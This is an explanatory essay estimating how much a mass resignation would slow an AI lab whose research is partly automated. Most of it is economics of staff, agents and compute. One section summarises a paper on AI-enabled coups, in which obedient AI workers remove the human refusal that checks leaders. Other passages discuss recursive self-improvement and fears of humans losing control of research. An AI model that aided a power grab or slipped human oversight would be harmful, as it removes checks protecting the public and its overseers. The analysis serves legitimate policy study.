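# How much a mass resignation would slow an AI lab whose research is largely automated

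## The question and the parts of a lab's research

A frontier AI lab is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. For most of their history, these labs could do no research without their researchers, so nobody had much reason to ask how the work would go if the researchers left. The question matters now because the labs are handing a growing part of the work to AI models. If most of the research and engineering staff resigned within weeks, a lab would still have its models and the computers that run them. Nobody knows how much slower its research would then go, or how much of the work would have to be automated for the loss to barely show. People inside the labs have already begun to make career decisions that depend on the answer.

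### Quitting, striking or staying

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic. He had worked for three years on how to train AI models, mostly at OpenAI. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Other researchers had left labs with such warnings before, including Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024 (NDTV, *AI Could Kill All Humans*). This time two of Coxon's senior colleagues, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly backed much of what he said while staying at the company.

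According to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, staff at several labs then gathered in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and some pressed their executives for a pause. In the same week Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She asked those who remained in their jobs to consider "how to use your leverage in staying". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives who doubted that they could safely slow down alone and urged governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field. Staff can slow a lab by withdrawing their labour without any of those parties agreeing to it.

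How much a mass resignation would slow a lab depends on how much the lab needs the people who leave. In November 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander argued that skilled AI researchers are so few that a company could not easily replace a striking group. If a dozen of the best threatened to walk out, management would want to negotiate regardless of what labour law required. Staff at two rival labs could also promise each other to strike if either company took a dangerous step, which would weaken the excuse that the other company will take it anyway. But this leverage is temporary, because recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, could start to make researchers obsolete "as soon as next year". Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* had made a similar point in May, when Google DeepMind's UK staff voted to unionise. It argued that researchers who succeed in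 automating research lose their leverage first, and everybody else loses theirs afterwards.

Many lab employees expect AI research to be largely automated. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier labs signed a letter saying that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research" and asking the US government to support the development of tools for pacing it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reprints the letter in full.

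Some evidence suggests that researchers have power now. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars for the most elite, and says that OpenAI's president dropped a planned $25 million donation to a political group that some researchers had criticised. Then, on 1 October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they disputed this in a public letter. Neither episode shows how fast research would go without researchers. A company may give way to protect its reputation among the people it wants to hire and keep, which is part of podcast host Rob Wiblin's explanation for why staff protests succeed. Dismissing three safety researchers also shows very little about how a company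 would manage without the hundreds of people who train its models.

Other people doubt that leaving would slow AI progress much. In one forum debate, a defender of staying guessed that if only some of the worried staff quit, AI would slow by about 1 per cent, while the field would lose a tenth of its awareness of the dangers. One reason, given in a reply to *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a forum post that begs staff to quit, is that the replacement would probably be almost as good at the research and care far less about the risk.

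The 1 per cent figure was a guess made during an argument, without any calculation, and it was about a few worried researchers leaving rather than a mass resignation. Colleagues can cover for one researcher in a hundred, and a recruiter can fill the post, but if nine in ten leave, few people remain to cover the work and there are many more posts to fill. So losing the worried few might barely slow research, even if the lab could not do without its staff as a whole.

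The dispute also concerns attention and conscience. Alexander opposes what he calls SURA, "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the position that worried employees should quit whatever their role. The blogger thezvi, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that people who quit with a public warning help raise awareness and win support for a pause. That may be true even if their leaving doesn't slow the lab.

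### Refusal as a check on leaders

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) raised a political version of the worry before the resignations of 2026. It starts from the observation that even dictators rely on other people. Soldiers may decline to join a coup, and officials may resign rather than carry out an order, as two heads of the US Justice Department did in 1973 when President Nixon wanted to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. AI workers who obeyed one person would remove this check, and could also make strikes ineffective.

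In one of their scenarios, an AI project creates a system to replace its senior engineers. Some of the engineers push for ethical limits on it, but management argues successfully that the limits would harm productivity. The system then complies with any legal instruction, including ones that could later help somebody seize power.

Davidson and colleagues consider AI that surpasses top human experts, far beyond the systems of 2025. But a threat to resign would lose force well before that point, as soon as leaders believed they could manage without the staff. They might believe this too early and discover their mistake only after the staff had left. So it matters how the loss from a mass resignation shrinks as automation rises, not only when it reaches zero.

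Besides the threat of lost output, employees restrain their leaders by knowing what goes on and being able to report it. That power depends more on their presence than on their productivity. AI systems might also refuse orders. Davidson and colleagues expect pressure to make these systems follow laws and ethical norms as well as the leaders' instructions.

### What leaves and what stays

Suppose that 90 per cent of a lab's researchers and engineers leave within a few weeks, while the executives, lawyers, sales staff and people who run the data centres stay. No leading lab has lost its staff this way, although most of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign in a letter of November 2023.

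The company keeps its model weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. With the weights, the software and enough computers, it can keep running the model. It also keeps its code, its data, any logs of past experiments, and its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. Some companies are gathering still more. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that Meta's Model Capability Initiative collects employees' mouse movements and keystrokes as training data for AI models, and that over 1,600 workers have signed a petition against it. The company loses the departing employees' working hours and whatever they knew but never recorded.

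The case rests on some simplifying assumptions: the leavers take no code and sabotage nothing, the agents keep following instructions from the remaining staff, investors keep paying for the computers, and the 10 per cent who stay are a fair cross-section of the staff. The last assumption is perhaps the least realistic, because the most worried people would leave first in a protest, and they may cluster in particular teams. A strike would be a different case, since strikers can return to work the day it ends.

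### A lower pace and a delay

Pace is the rate at which a lab improves its algorithms and models, not the quality of the models it already has. The day after a mass resignation, customers would still be using the same model and would not see any slowdown.

Let *r* be the lab's pace after the resignation, divided by the pace it would have had if everyone had stayed. At *r* = 0.5 research goes half as fast. A delay is something else: the number of months by which the lab ends up behind where it would have been. If the pace stays at *r* for *T* months and then recovers fully, the delay *D* is

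D = (1 − r) × T

A lab's drop in pace should be considered separately from the total time it loses, as some invented figures show. A lab that works at half pace for six months ends up three months behind. So does a lab that stops completely for three months and then returns at once to its former pace. A lab that permanently runs at nine-tenths of its former pace loses 1.2 months every year.

The formula assumes that the lab would otherwise have moved at a steady pace. If its research had been accelerating, the lab would lose more progress at the same *r*, because each month would have brought more than the last. An estimate of the slowdown is therefore incomplete without a duration, and the forum's 1 per cent has none. The delay is also to one lab and not to AI in general, since its rivals carry on and may well hire the people who left.

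### One research cycle

Labs use computing power, or compute, in several ways. Training sets a model's weights. Software gives the model vast amounts of text to predict, or problems to solve, and adjusts the weights step by step to improve the results. Inference is running a trained model to answer a question or do a job. An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so it uses inference compute. It receives a goal and writes an action, such as a command to a computer. Software executes the command and returns the output, and the model then writes its next action, until it finishes or stops without finishing. Experiment compute (*E*) is the compute a lab uses to test research ideas, often by training small models that serve only as tests. All of these can draw on the same stock of chips, so a lab that runs more agents may have less compute left to test the ideas they propose.

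Research is a cycle that starts with an idea, such as a researcher's hunch that a model would learn more from the same texts in a different order. Coming up with an idea takes almost no compute. Agents can produce ideas in bulk, but people still choose the direction. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese newsletter article that retells interviews from New York Magazine, reports that researchers still have to give AI its ideas and direction, and that Coxon feared the moment when humans would begin to lose control of the research process.

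The next step is coding, which here means changing the program that feeds texts to the model and checking that the change works as intended. An agent can write the code, run the tests and fix what fails, while a staff member explains what the code is for and reviews the result.

The experiment then trains pairs of small models at several sizes, with one model in each pair using the old order and the other using the new. This stage depends mostly on compute. Agents can start the jobs and restart those that crash, but once a run has started, neither they nor the staff can do much to speed it up except give it more chips.

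The results are hard to interpret. The new order may have done better because of luck, a bug, or a test that measures something other than learning. It may also help small models but not large ones. Agents can plot the curves and repeat the comparison with other random seeds, but an experienced researcher may remember that a similar gain disappeared in larger models two years ago and that nobody wrote it up.

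Then somebody must decide which of the many ideas under test will go into the next large training run. Making the decision takes little compute, but the run itself uses a great deal, and a lab does not have the resources to repeat it for every combination of ideas. Senior staff have traditionally made this decision. Agents can prepare the evidence, and could in principle make the decision too, if the lab's leaders trusted them to.

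The large training run may occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Machines fail and training sometimes becomes unstable, so engineers and agents watch the measurements and decide when to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. At the end the lab has a better model, which can also serve as a better agent in the next cycle.

Staff (*L*) are the lab's own human researchers and engineers. AI labour (*X*) is the research work done by agents, counted in human-researcher equivalents. If the agents do as much work as fifty researchers would, *X* is 50. Staff and AI labour together supply cognitive labour (*G*), the combined thinking, coding and judging. The automated share (*α*) is the fraction of research tasks, weighted by the human time they need, that AI can do without people. It is easy to overestimate, because agents might write all of a lab's code and *α* would still be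 well below 1 if people had to read the results and make the decisions.

The resignation cuts *L* by nine-tenths but doesn't change the number of chips. It would slow some parts of the cycle more than others. Coding might barely slow, while the few people left might have more results than they had time to judge. Their attention would then be the bottleneck, the input so scarce that adding more of the others barely raises output. The harm also wouldn't be visible immediately. A large run already under way might finish roughly on time, so the lab might release a better model months after most of its designers had left. Outsiders would then have to wait for the next model to see what the lab had lost.

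## How staff, AI agents and computing power combine to produce research

If nine-tenths of a lab's staff left, its research output would probably fall by less than nine-tenths, because the agents and computers would keep working. The size of the drop depends on how well they can make up for the missing people. Economists model this with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. No lab has published one for its research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out the parts of one and lists the numbers outsiders would need to complete it.

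### Two layers

A simple model has two layers. In the first, staff (*L*) and AI labour (*X*) combine to produce cognitive labour (*G*). In the second, cognitive labour combines with experiment compute (*E*) to produce research input (*R*), the total effort that goes into finding better algorithms. The model therefore treats whether agents can do what people do separately from whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

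Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and its agents do as much work as another 1,000. If the agents can do every task that people can, *G* is *L* + *X*. If 900 people leave, *G* falls from 2,000 to 1,100, or by 45 per cent. But agents may need supervision. If one person can supervise only as much agent work as one researcher would do, the 100 people who stay can use only a tenth of the agents, and *G* falls to 200, or by 90 per cent. Real labs presumably lie between these two cases, depending on the share of tasks that AI can do without people.

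A lab could try to fill the gap by raising *X*, either with more agents or with better ones. Cunningham and colleagues write AI labour as *K* × *C*^γ, where *K* is the inference compute that the agents use, *C* is the model's capability, and γ (gamma) sets how much capability counts relative to the number of agents. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The 2023 estimates they cite imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3, so using a model that scores one point higher has the same effect as adding 16 to 35 per cent more of the old agents.

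Adding agents may not help for long, though. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which an agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. Human contributors to the same project needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agent's first improvements were cheap, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. This was one run on one narrow task, so it is weak evidence about a whole lab. If the pattern is common, a lab that had lost its staff could not replace them just by giving its agents more chips.

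### How well thinking and experiments replace each other

The second layer needs a formula that allows for different degrees of substitution. A standard choice is

R = [w G^ρ + (1 − w) E^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ_c

The compute elasticity, σ_c, measures how easily cognitive labour and experiment compute replace each other, and *w* is the weight on cognitive labour. For simplicity, *G*, *E* and *R* are measured relative to their levels before anybody left, so all three start at 1. If *w* and σ_c are both 0.5, then ρ is −1. If *G* then halves and *E* stays the same, *R* falls to 1 ÷ (0.5/0.5 + 0.5/1), or about 0.67.

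As σ_c approaches 0, each experiment takes a fixed amount of thinking and a fixed amount of compute. *R* then equals the smaller of *G* and *E*. If the two start equal, halving *G* halves *R*, but doubling *G* leaves *R* unchanged because compute is the bottleneck.

At σ_c = 1, ρ is 0 and the formula would divide by zero, so its limit is used instead, which is the Cobb-Douglas function, R = G^w × E^(1−w). With *w* still at 0.5, halving *G* reduces *R* to 0.71 and doubling *G* raises it to 1.41. Increasing either input raises *R*, but each addition raises it by less than the one before.

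When σ_c is very large, the inputs are near-perfect substitutes, and *R* is close to wG + (1 − w)E. Halving *G* then reduces *R* to 0.75. Even a lab with no cognitive labour would still produce half as much research, which is hard to believe because a person or an AI agent has to decide what the computers should test. This case is therefore useful mainly as a lower bound on the loss.

### From research input to pace

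Cunningham and colleagues measure progress by algorithmic efficiency (*A*), which doubles when a lab needs only half as much training compute to reach the same capability. By their account, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. They start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. With *R* as the input, it is

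increase in A per month ∝ R^λ × A^(1−β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Pace is the growth of *A* in proportion to its present level, so dividing by *A* gives

pace ∝ R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. People working at the same time sometimes try the same idea, so twice the input may bring less than twice the discoveries. If λ = 1, nothing is lost to duplication, but if λ = 0.5, a lab needs four times the input to double its pace.

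Duplication softens the loss when people leave. On the day of a mass resignation *A* has not changed, so the ratio *r* of the new pace to the old one is

r = (R after ÷ R before)^λ

If *R* falls to a quarter, pace also falls to a quarter when λ = 1, but only to a half when λ = 0.5, because some of the leavers' work would have duplicated work that continues. This is true only on average, since if everyone who understood one line of research leaves together, nobody remains whose work overlapped with theirs.

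The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. With β = 0.5, a lab whose algorithms have become four times as efficient improves them half as fast with the same input. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report on runaway AI progress by the research organisation Forethought, illustrates the effect with an example. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same computers can then run two researchers. The next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen. The three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, even though the workforce doubles each time.

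β makes no difference to the immediate drop in pace, but it matters later. The ideas that the lab failed to find are still there, and they are easier than the ones it would otherwise have reached by then. So a lab that has fallen behind recovers part of its relative pace even if its research input stays just as far below what it would have been.

Published estimates are of little use for judging how much duplication would reduce the loss from a mass resignation, because they measure the ratio λ/β, not λ itself. The ratio is the long-run percentage growth in *A* for each 1 per cent of growth in *R*. Cunningham and colleagues take *A* and *R* to have each roughly tripled every year, which makes the ratio about 1. Forethought suggests 1 to 4, or about 0.5 to 2 if computing hardware stopped growing. But a ratio of 1 fits λ = β = 1 and λ = β = 0.5 equally well, and these imply very different losses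 on the day the staff leave.

Models also improve because labs train them with more compute. In Cunningham and colleagues' framework, capability depends on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute. They cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so the product grows twelve- to fifteenfold a year. If a resignation stopped all algorithmic progress, the product could still grow four- to fivefold a year, provided that the remaining engineers could make ever larger training runs work. An *r* calculated from algorithms alone may therefore overstate how much a resignation would slow improvement in the lab's models.

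On the other hand, worse algorithms produce worse models, which make weaker agents for the next round of research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on the capabilities index has recently raised research productivity by about 9 per cent. They base this on a fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported for themselves, a figure Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. If the increase per point were above about 15 per cent, AI progress would accelerate without any growth in other inputs, and a lab that fell behind would fall further and further behind. At 9 per cent, the feedback makes the loss larger but doesn't make it grow forever.

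### Estimating the value of staff from spending

One can estimate from a lab's spending how much a few researchers contribute, without knowing σ_c. If the last million dollars a lab spent on staff added more to its research than the last million it spent on experiment compute, the lab should have hired more people and rented fewer chips. A lab that spends sensibly keeps shifting money until both add the same amount. At that point, if staff account for 40 per cent of research spending, losing 1 per cent of them reduces research input by about 0.4 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues prove this for a lab that minimises its costs and whose research input doubles when all the inputs double. If the lab has misjudged, its spending still shows what it believed each input was worth.

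OpenAI's figures for 2024 allow a rough calculation. TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI's Wild Financial Position* puts salaries at $700 million, based on projections the company sent to investors. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI companies, cites press reports that put research compute at $1 billion. Agents probably did little of the research that year, so staff can stand for all of *G*. Their share of the combined spending is 700 ÷ (700 + 1,000), or 0.41, so losing 10 per cent of staff would have reduced research input by about 4 per cent.

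The division is correct, but both numbers are doubtful. TheWrap's salary figure does not separate researchers from other employees, and it probably leaves out equity, which can be a large part of a researcher's pay. Fortune (2024) notes that OpenAI's projected loss for that year excluded equity. *AI Leadership Makes for a Difficult Balance Sheet* cites a guess by the news site The Information that OpenAI's roughly 1,500 employees cost $1.5 billion, including equity.

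The compute figure is probably much too low. OpenAI spread the cost of its research compute over "multiple years", and Epoch AI, assuming two years, puts the actual spending at $2 billion. OpenAI also spent $3 billion on what it called training. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separated the two, so Epoch combines them into a total of $5 billion. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate that only a tenth of this compute went on the final training runs of released models. The remaining $4.5 billion is a closer measure of spending on experiment compute. With staff costs of $1.5 billion, staff's share of combined spending on staff and experiment compute is 0.25. With salaries of $700 million, it would be only 0.13.

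Later accounts also suggest that staff receive less than half of research spending. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public*, reports from audited documents that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025. According to TechSpot, $10.59 billion of this went to Microsoft, which rents computers to OpenAI. Even if all the rest had gone to staff, their share would have been 45 per cent. It was surely less, because that money also had to cover data and any other suppliers of computing power.

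An input's share of spending can still misrepresent its importance if labs cannot buy as much of it as they want. Some researchers are so rare that a lab would hire more of them at the going rate if it could, so they are worth more than they cost. The same applies to chips. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* quotes Anthropic as saying that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". It is not clear which shortage is worse, so staff could matter more or less than their share of spending suggests.

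The 2024 figures also exclude agents, which now matter much more. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1 per cent or less, but the statement does not give the final figure. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what any lab spends on inference for research. Tom's Hardware estimates from Anthropic's filing that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, but Anthropic does not say how much went on each.

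Labs publish at most their total headcount, not the number of people who do research, and it is unclear what they use their experiment compute for. Evidence on σ_c is inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs could measure σ_c by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. An easier method is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. To estimate the effect of a mass resignation, it would be more useful to ask what they could still do with a tenth of the researchers.

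### Why a mass resignation is different

Multiplying the staff's cost share by the fraction of staff who leave gives a good estimate of the lost research input only when the loss is small. As more researchers leave, each remaining one becomes more valuable, because the same computers have fewer people to direct them. Under Cobb-Douglas with a share of 0.41, losing the first tenth of the staff reduces research input by about 4 per cent of its original level, while losing the ninth tenth reduces it by another 13 per cent of that level. The total loss after 90 per cent of the staff have left is 61 per cent, compared with the 37 per cent found by multiplying 0.41 by 90 per cent.

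The table applies the formula to a 90 per cent fall in cognitive labour, with experiment compute unchanged. The share in each column is the weight *w*. A share of 0.8 is far higher than the spending figures suggest, but it could be right if researchers are worth several times their pay.

| Compute elasticity (σ_c) | Loss of research input, share 0.25 | Share 0.41 | Share 0.8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
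| Near 0 (fixed proportions, no slack) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 44% | 61% | 84% |
| 2 | 31% | 48% | 79% |
| Very large (near-perfect substitutes) | 23% | 37% | 72% |

The shortcut's 37 per cent is correct only in the bottom row, where thinking and experiments can replace each other almost perfectly. It is too low for smaller values of σ_c, and at a share of 0.25 the loss can range from 23 to 90 per cent. Even someone who knew exactly what a lab paid its staff could therefore predict only a little about how it would manage without them.

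These figures are losses of research input, and pace would fall by less because of duplication. With λ = 0.5, the 61 per cent loss of input becomes a 38 per cent loss of pace. The table also assumes that *G* falls by the same proportion as staff, as it would if agents did nothing or could do nothing without supervision. In the earlier example where agents could work alone, *G* fell by 45 per cent, which would reduce research input by only 22 per cent under Cobb-Douglas with a share of 0.41.

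The lab could also spend the saved salaries on compute. In the 2024 example, 90 per cent of the $700 million salary bill would pay for 63 per cent more experiment compute, which would shrink the Cobb-Douglas loss from 61 to 48 per cent. But chips are hard to get at short notice. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic buys its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the money might not help until long after the staff had left.

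Fixed proportions can also produce a much smaller loss than the 90 per cent in the table, which is for a lab with just enough cognitive labour to keep its chips busy. If the lab had enough for five times as many experiments as its chips could run, it could still run half as many as before after the resignation. With ten times as much as it needed, it would lose nothing. No sensible lab would employ ten times as many researchers as it needed, but agents could provide spare labour much more cheaply. If agents did nine times as much work as the staff, and could do it without them, losing 90 per cent of the staff would cut cognitive labour by only 9 per cent. Research would then not slow at all if the lab had previously had about a tenth more cognitive labour than its chips could use.

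## How far computing power limits what researchers add

If computing power limits a lab's research, losing researchers matters less, as long as those who remain have enough good ideas to keep the chips busy. Suppose that 1,000 researchers have ideas for 3,000 experiments a month and the lab's chips can run only 1,000. If half of the researchers left, the rest would still have ideas for 1,500, so the chips would run as many experiments as before. If 900 left, the other 100 would have ideas for only 300, and most of the chips would stand idle or run experiments that nobody had thought through.

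Losing as much as 90 per cent of its staff could still do a lab serious damage even if compute is the bottleneck in AI progress, as is often claimed. The damage depends on how much spare thinking the lab had and on how easily compute can replace thinking, which is the compute elasticity σ_c. Estimates of σ_c for AI research vary widely.

### Four labs and two opposite answers

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether AI that improves itself would stall for lack of compute. It uses 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, from DeepMind (2014 to 2024), OpenAI (from 2016), Anthropic (from 2022) and the Chinese lab DeepSeek (from 2023).

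Their method relies on prices. Over that decade computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If chips can easily replace people, labs should have responded by using far more compute per person. If every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, cheaper chips should have made no difference to the ratio. For a lab that minimises its costs, the production function from the previous section implies

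ln(E ÷ L) = σ_c × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant

so σ_c is the slope of a line through the data. It is roughly the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did none of the thinking before 2025, so staff stand for all cognitive labour.

The estimated slope was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. This estimate implies that compute and researchers are strong substitutes, and that a lab with plenty of chips could do without many of its researchers.

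But experiments become more expensive as models grow. An idea that works in a tiny model may fail in a large one, so researchers may need to test it near full size. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried using the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run as the second input, measured as its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. Chips got cheaper, but training runs grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages. With training compute added to the regression, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that research labor and experiments must be combined in fixed proportions.

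Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with different samples and methods and describe the results as qualitatively similar. That is true of the near-frontier version, where every elasticity estimate lay between −0.77 and 0.13. The raw-compute estimates were less stable, at 1.49 (standard error 0.67) for the years from 2020 and 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. An elasticity of 0.89 would make people and compute weak complements.

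The data are also poor. Nobody outside the labs had yearly figures for research compute, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn in a footnote that their second estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result. The second regression fits almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98, because research compute is just training compute divided by three, which puts the same variable on both sides of the equation. The close fit is therefore not evidence that the estimate is right.

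The ratio of experiment compute to training compute, taken here as one third, may be far too low. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate that a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute went on final training runs, which would make experiment compute nine times training compute. An error that stayed constant wouldn't change the slope, but a ratio that drifted over the decade would.

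Commenters found further problems in a draft that Whitfill and Wu posted to an online forum. One calculated that, by the paper's method, OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 would have cost about $30 million, although the company reportedly spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. Another pointed out that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. The raw-compute version ignores this effect, and Whitfill and Wu agreed that the effect would make their estimate wrong.

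A third objection was that labs may not minimise their costs in the way the method requires. The commenter guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would speed up its work 1.5 times and doubling its chips only 1.18 times, yet the company spends more on chips. Perhaps it can't absorb new staff any faster. If so, the ratio of people to chips reflects how quickly a lab can hire and train staff, and is weak evidence of how well one can replace the other. If the guess also holds in reverse, so that each halving of the staff divides the pace by 1.5, losing 90 per cent of researchers in a mass resignation would leave about 26 per cent of the pace.

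Whitfill and Wu suggest one reason to prefer their near-frontier version. Adding training compute to the regression completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input. But if both versions are wrong, the added variable could just as well have made the estimate worse. A year later, both co-authored Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which describes their earlier findings as inconclusive.

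### A fit over five decades

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) covers the whole field over about fifty years. Its Cobb-Douglas function, which sets σ_c at 1, has an exponent of 0.2 for compute and 0.8 for labour. With these exponents, losing 90 per cent of researchers would reduce output by 84 per cent.

Douglas and Verstyuk based the exponents on the American industry that sells scientific research and development services, not on data on AI. Pay accounts for about 80 per cent of value added in that industry, compared with 55 per cent in the economy as a whole, and they took labour's exponent from that share. They then checked whether the function could reproduce the growth of AI. Their inputs were America's stock of computing power and the number of people employed there as computer scientists and systems analysts. Their measures of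 output included papers, patents, chess ratings and scores on machine-learning benchmarks.

The function fits fairly well. Computing power doubled roughly every two years, so it grew about 32-fold in ten. Raising 32 to the power of 0.2 gives 2, and papers and patents did double every ten years. Benchmark performance grew faster, doubling every two and a half to three years. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect this is because AI was taking a growing share of all computing. Revenue at Nvidia, the chip maker, rose from the equivalent of 3 per cent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 per cent in 2022.

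There are three good reasons not to apply the 0.8 to a single lab. First, it comes from an industry that spends most of its money on people, whereas a frontier lab spends more on chips than on staff. The same reasoning applied to OpenAI's accounts gave a staff share between 0.13 and 0.45. Second, the historical fit is better evidence about compute than about labour, because the 0.8 depends on the assumption that the two exponents add up to 1. Third, a lab that lost its own staff could still read what everyone else published, whereas there would be far fewer new ideas for anyone to use if nine-tenths of all AI researchers stopped work.

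### Epoch and Forethought on smaller experiments

The best-developed argument about compute limits concerns a sudden, large increase in a lab's cognitive labour. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without new hardware. Epoch AI argued that this could stall for lack of compute to run experiments. It had no estimate of σ_c for AI research, so it cited a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval, which put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7.

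If σ_c is below 1, a fixed stock of compute limits how fast research can go. At a σ_c of 0.7, with equal weight on thinking and experiments, even unlimited thinking could make research only about six times faster. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this limit is implausibly low. Its author doubts that the limit is as low as 30 times, which would put σ_c between about 0.83 and 1.

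The manufacturing figure may exaggerate the limits on AI research, mainly because an AI lab can save computing power in ways that a factory can't save on machines. The lab can test ideas on smaller models, design the tests better and stop failing experiments early. More efficient algorithms also let it run more experiments on the same chips.

Small experiments may be no substitute for tests near the frontier. Forethought argues that if near-frontier tests were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips and the world could run fewer of these tests. But the number that each leading lab ran need not have fallen. A lab that once spent $1 million on a model and now spends $100 million can still spend another $50 million on 500 test runs, each a thousandth of the size of the final one.

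History is stronger evidence against the idea that people need a fixed amount of raw compute. One commenter on Forethought's argument estimated that the compute available for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while human labour at the frontier had grown 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If compute and labour were strict complements, labs would by now have so much compute that buying more would be pointless, yet they keep buying it. This argument is weaker against the version based on near-frontier experiments, because the number of those experiments has changed much less.

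After a mass resignation, the lab would have to use compute to replace some of the researchers' thinking. It could run experiments at a larger scale, so that the results needed less interpretation, or have software search through thousands of designs. The formula assumes that this is as easy as using extra thinking to save compute, but in practice it may not be. A good researcher can often see that an experiment is unnecessary, but a lab can't work out which experiment to run just by adding chips.

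In a thought experiment closer to a mass resignation, the same commenter imagined a company with OpenAI's chips whose staff think ten times more slowly, and whose best researcher is about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. The commenter guessed that it would make progress perhaps ten times more slowly. Forethought's author replied that, under the near-frontier version of the formula, extra compute would be useless to such a company, whereas real researchers say they want more. But the author found this hard to believe, because the company could still use more chips for automated searches or larger experiments. A lab that had lost nine-tenths of its staff might well resemble the imaginary company, though it would be somewhat better off because the remaining staff would think at normal speed and some of them would be excellent.

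All of these estimates are less reliable for a change as large as a 90 per cent resignation, which would raise compute per person tenfold within weeks. According to Forethought, economists usually estimate the elasticity from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. Longer-run estimates tend to be higher, since firms have time to reorganise. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the stock of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and lab staff two- to threefold. At those rates compute per person grows by at most 65 per cent a year, so a tenfold rise would normally take more than four years. The remaining staff would have more compute per person than any lab had yet learned to use.

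### What researchers themselves report

Researchers might know better than economists what slows their work. *Resource Democratization* describes a survey of more than 500 AI researchers, who expressed more concern about shortages of talent and data than about access to compute. Academics and industry researchers differed little. This counts against the view that compute alone determines how fast research goes. But the researchers' concern about talent doesn't show how much would get done without it, and most AI researchers don't work at frontier labs.

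METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, between February and April 2026 about how much more value they create with AI tools. Their answers are evidence about how much work agents can do (*X*), not about whether compute can replace people. The interviews in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* covered compute, but they focused on how much faster a decade of progress might go, not on how much progress would remain with a tenth of the staff.

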